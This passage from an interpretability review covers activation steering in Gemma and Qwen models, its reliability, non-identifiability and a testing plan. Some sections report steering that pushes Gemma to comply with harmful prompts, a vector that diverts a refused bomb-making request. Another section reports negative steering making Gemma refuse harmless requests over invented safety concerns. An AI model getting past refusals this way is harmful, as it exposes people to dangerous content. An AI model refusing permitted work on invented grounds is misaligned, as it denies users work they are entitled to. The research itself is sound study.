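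Two other results support the first explanation. The positive and negative effects were nearly equal when at least one task was harmful. Under the evil persona, which dislikes harmless tasks, boosting one of two harmless tasks raised its chance of being chosen above 70%, compared with about 50% for the default Assistant.

### The Qwen pilot

The same method barely worked on Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe's correlation with utilities at the steered layer was higher than Gemma's (0.946 against 0.874), but the swing was only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. The pilot used ten pairs and six layers at a strength of 5%. The 0.06 was the largest of six swings that averaged about 0.01, so it may well be noise. At the same layer, strengths from 10% to 200% gave swings between 0.05 and 0.17, with no clear trend.

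Gilg and colleagues point out that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and that steering along one direction tends to be weaker in such models. The choice of layers is another possible reason. Steering worked best on Gemma at layers 17 to 26, roughly 27–42% of the way through the network, but the Qwen pilot tested only layers at 25% and 50% depth. Ten pairs are enough to rule out a Gemma-sized effect at the layers tested, but the most promising range remains untested.

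The comparison does show that a probe's accuracy at a layer doesn't guarantee effective steering there. Gemma's results alone show this, since its probe was most accurate at layer 32, well after the best layer for steering.

### The same vector in other settings

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma's choices under six persona prompts, using the vector they had trained on the default Assistant. The swing averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. They could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, so the vector does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. Steering also worked when the evil persona's description came in an earlier turn than the tasks. The model then chose the boosted task 90% of the time, compared with 94% when the description and the tasks shared a turn.

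Steering had more complicated effects on open-ended requests. Steering at +5% on every token raised compliance with harmful prompts from 0% to 65%, while steering at −5% made Gemma refuse some harmless requests by inventing safety concerns. But strong positive steering sometimes made Gemma turn down work as beneath it, so neither direction simply makes it more willing. When asked to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, Gemma gave answers from 0 to 12.

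The effect on tone depended on the persona. Under the evil persona, a push of +3% raised a judge model's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at about 1.02 at every strength. A direction that controls pairwise choices consistently can evidently have different effects on free text.

How strongly a model can be steered before its answers become incoherent also differs between settings. At a strength of 10%, about 90% of Gemma's answers in the choice test passed a coherence check, but 97% of its answers to open-ended prompts were incoherent. This is because the open-ended test steered every token, at a slightly later layer.

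Other models also respond to steering when the prompt is not neutral. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, steered three code-writing models towards particular programming languages and libraries. The steering vectors often influenced the output even when the prompt asked for the opposite choice, a harder test than a prompt that states no preference.

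### Does Gemma normally use the direction?

These results don't show that Gemma normally uses this direction to choose. Deleting it left 98–99% of choices unchanged, as described earlier. The pushes may also be larger than anything that occurs naturally. If all 5,376 dimensions contributed equally to an activation's length, its component along any one direction would be about 1.4% of the total, and a 6% push would be more than four times that. Real activations are uneven, so the pushes should be compared with how much projections onto the preference vector naturally vary.

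Another experiment in the same study comes closer to normal operation because it uses activations that Gemma produced itself, so their size is natural. Gilg and colleagues ran each pair in both orders, copied the activation at the end of the user's turn from one run, and pasted it into the other. Doing this at all layers flipped 56.9% of choices. Doing it at any single layer from 28 to 34 flipped more than half of them.

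The flips came from copying the whole activation, so they can't be attributed to the preference vector. A more specific test would swap only the component along the vector between a liked and a disliked task, at the task tokens in layers 17 to 26. If swapping these naturally occurring values changed the choice, that would be much better evidence that the model uses the direction.

### Effects that reverse from one input to the next

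Steering can look reliable on average while failing on many individual inputs, as Tan, Chanin and colleagues reported early on in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They found that spurious biases in the inputs affected how well steering worked on each one. Vectors often carried over to new settings, but for several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made them fail.

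Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is unreliable. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each dataset, they built vectors from 250 examples, using seven formats for the training prompts, and measured how steering changed the gap between the two answers' scores on 500 other examples. Every format had a positive average effect, but steering pushed about a third of all samples away from the target answer. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. If steering added the same constant to the log odds of every input, no samples would have moved the wrong way.

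The best predictor of how well steering worked was how closely the individual activation differences agreed. When the differences in a dataset pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and fewer samples moved in the opposite direction from the one intended. Datasets whose positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector were also easier to steer.

The link with effect size is partly arithmetic. If every difference has length 1 and any two have an average cosine of ρ, the average of many differences has a length of about √ρ. That is 0.8 when ρ is 0.64, but only 0.2 when ρ is 0.04. Braun and colleagues mostly added the average at its raw length, so a dataset with scattered differences would also have had a shorter steering vector. The link with reversed samples is more informative, because shortening a vector makes small effects smaller without changing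 their sign.

High agreement doesn't prove that a preference is coherent, because differences that share a format or an answer token also agree. The vector would then steer reliably towards that token.

In a thesis on the same datasets, Braun concludes that steering is unreliable because a single added vector is too simple for behaviors that the model represents nonlinearly. That would explain the scattered differences, but so would a dataset whose questions have little in common. Testing whether a nonlinear method steers the model reliably on the same datasets would help distinguish the two explanations.

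### Predicting where a vector will work

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tests another predictor, the logit lens, which feeds an activation from an intermediate layer straight into the model's output step. Its accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct next token ranks first.

Billa built 25 families of prompts, each with two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer, and compared 24 of them on five models. The logit lens's accuracy at its best layer correlated strongly with the largest change steering made to the target token's probability (rank correlation 0.86–0.91). Some of this correlation comes from families that score near zero on both measures. Among families with accuracy above 10%, the correlation was 0.50–0.52 in two of the smaller models and 0.84–0.93 in the other three.

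A trained probe's accuracy did not indicate where steering would work. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe classified prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. In one demonstration, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris", which worked at layer 22 but not at layer 13, the middle layer that researchers often choose by default.

The logit lens also fails in some cases. For gendered pronouns, its accuracy was 50%, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the probability already being around 0.4, leaving little room for improvement. That seems unconvincing, because a probability of 0.4 leaves plenty of room and is close to where a constant shift in log odds changes the probability most.

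The rule probably applies best to single-token answers. Near the end of a network, a vector that raises the score of "Paris" acts almost directly on the output, much like the difference between two output vectors in the section on reward models. Billa found that the logit lens usually stays at zero for the first 70–80% of the layers, but Gilg and colleagues' steering worked best about 37% of the way through the network. They steered on the task text, and later layers had to carry the effect to the answer. The logit lens can't detect that kind of influence because it only measures what the next token would be.

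### The null-space argument

Suppose a steering vector does work reliably. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that its effect still can't reveal which direction represents the concept. For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \lambda J s$$

where $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each output score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If some vector $n$ has $Jn = 0$, then $s + n$ has exactly the same effect as $s$. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer equally well, although they are 79 degrees apart.

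The algebra is right, but it doesn't show how many such vectors a real model has or whether the ambiguity matters. $J$ changes with the prompt, so $n$ must have no effect on any of the prompts, not just on one. In the example, every vector with the same effect has the same first coordinate, so removing the part that has no effect leaves the same effective component, (1, 0), each time.

To estimate how many directions have no effect on the output, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions along which activations varied over 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so the count had to be small. The count also doesn't show which directions affect the output, because a push along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still change the output strongly. Venkatesh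 and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the ones that have no effect.

### Adding a random vector to one that already works

In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each and compared the results on 100 prompts. The average difference in trait scores was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. With two groups of 100, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.11, so the added vector had almost no detectable effect.

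Steering with the original vector plus a perpendicular one doesn't show that many directions steer. If the original vector has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only about 11 degrees and leaves the original component at full strength. The result would be the same if only one direction affected the trait. Showing that a second direction steers would require using it without the first.

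A further test used vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and of the same length. Adding one still moved the model's output scores between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as the steering vector had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different ratio, the change from adding a perpendicular vector divided by the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one. That ratio ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, and they conclude that perpendicular vectors are less disruptive than random ones.

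But in thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the steering vector anyway, so the two kinds hardly differ. The ratio is below 1 because adding a perpendicular vector of length $L$ moves the activation by $L$, whereas replacing a vector of length $L$ with a perpendicular one of the same length moves it by $\sqrt{2}L$. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 0.71. Qwen's five ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73.

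They also compared each steering vector with the leading direction from PCA on the same data. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the resulting trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. This would be stronger evidence if both vectors had large effects compared with no steering. Two vectors that point in partly opposite directions may give similar results because neither has much effect.

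Braun and colleagues' vectors are better evidence that a steering direction is not unique. Vectors made from the same questions in different prompt formats performed about equally well, even though the cosines between them were as low as 0.07. Estimation error can't explain the low cosines, because resampling a few hundred examples within one format gave cosines above 0.99. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector also depends on its training data. Refitting the probe without one of the five task sources gave cosines between 0.705 and 0.959 with the original direction.

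### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors that produce code

A dramatic example comes from a post on an AI research forum. Its author started with a vector of length 7 that made a small Qwen chat model answer in Python code, even when it was asked for bomb-making instructions. The author then searched for new vectors that had the same effect on activations eight layers later, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. About 700 gave nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original. Later vectors were less reliable, and after about a thousand, most produced refusals or harmful answers instead of code.

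Unlike a small random addition, each of these vectors works without the original, so they show that many directions can be sufficient. But they were much longer than the original, at around 20, and they stopped working when shortened to 7.

A linear model could allow this many vectors only under a demanding condition. Let $p$ be the shortest vector with the full effect. Every other vector with that effect then contains $p$ as a component, so a vector of length $L$ has a cosine of $|p|/L$ with it. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so the number of vectors is at most

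$$\left(\frac{L}{|p|}\right)^2$$

For 700 vectors of length 20, $p$ could be no longer than about 0.76, a ninth of the original vector's length.

Averaging the vectors tests this explanation. If all of them contain $p$, their average contains it too and should still produce code. But the average of the first 20 produced a refusal. Multiplying that average by √20, which restores its length, produced code. The later layers must therefore respond nonlinearly, and the vectors are more than a shared useful component $p$ plus irrelevant differences.

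It is less clear what the vectors show about how the model ordinarily represents code. The search optimized them to imitate an effect on one prompt and put no limit on their length, so they may rely on activations that never occur naturally. They reportedly also work on other prompts, which is evidence against an effect specific to one prompt. Checking whether normal code-writing activates these directions would be more informative than finding more of them.

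### Does preference training add a single vector?

Some researchers describe preference training as a kind of steering. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) present an argument that, under certain conditions, DPO amounts to adding one vector to the model's activations.

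The argument applies the earlier formula for choosing between "A" and "B" to a preferred next token $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The gap between their log probabilities is $(u_{y^+} - u_{y^-})\cdot h$, the dot product of the difference between their output vectors and the final activation $h$. Moving $h$ along $u_{y^+} - u_{y^-}$ widens the gap fastest, and this direction is the same for every prompt with the same token pair. If training makes only a small, roughly linear change, its effect resembles adding a fixed vector to $h$.

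Real preference data does not meet the first condition, because different pairs involve different tokens. Suppose "Yes" should be preferred to "No" in half of the data, and "Sorry" to "Sure" in the other half. If the four output vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the direction from "No" to "Yes" is perpendicular to the direction from "Sure" to "Sorry", and their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each. With 100 such pairs, the average has a cosine of 0.1 with each direction. For longer responses, the formula is exact only at the first token where the two responses differ.

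The idea that examples share a common direction is therefore an extra assumption, which Jafari and colleagues attribute to earlier work. A researcher can easily test it by subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's on many prompts, then measuring how much of the differences' total squared length lies along their average. The average alone doesn't show that the examples share a direction, because it can be computed for any set of differences.

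Jafari and colleagues' method changes the attention weights, so its effect can vary with the context. They compared its average effect with an ordinary steering vector for 150 concepts in six models. The two matched more closely for broad changes, such as a different language or output format, than for concepts like how an argument develops. They caution that a poor match with one vector doesn't rule out a closer match with another fixed direction.

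Performance comparisons also suggest, but don't establish, that steering works better when its effect can depend on context. On AxBench, a benchmark introduced by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), prompting beat every steering method they tested on two Gemma-2 models. Jafari and colleagues' method has since outperformed prompting there, with a combined score of 1.52 against 1.24 on the 9-billion-parameter model. The gain might come from letting the effect depend on context, but their method also has many more adjustable weights than a single vector and trains on a large pool of concepts.

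### A test plan for steering claims

Researchers should choose the layer, token positions and steering strength on one set of tasks, then test them unchanged on different tasks. The final test should vary the wording, the order of the options and their labels, and include personas and kinds of prompt not used to train the vector. For a new model, researchers should search for a layer across the full depth of the network. If the claim is about preferences in general, the test should also include open-ended requests, where Gemma's behavior differed most from its behavior in the choice test.

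Results should include the change in log odds for each pair and the share of pairs that move the wrong way, with close and lopsided pairs reported separately. The average choice rate can swing even when some pairs move the wrong way and others don't move at all. Steering each option on its own, in both directions, shows whether the vector can make an option more attractive or only less attractive.

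The controls should include many random vectors of the same length, applied to one option as well as to both. These show whether the effect depends on the direction, but not whether the original direction is the only one that produces it. To test that, researchers can steer with vectors from other prompt formats, or with the later probes from iterated projection, after removing any component along the original vector. If these vectors work at the same strength, the original direction is one of several that produce the effect. If they must be much longer to work, researchers should report that.

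Each setting needs its own coherence check and a test of some unrelated ability at every steering strength. It also helps to plot the steering strength against the natural range of projections onto the vector, because an effect that appears within that range is better evidence about ordinary choices than one that requires steering several times stronger.
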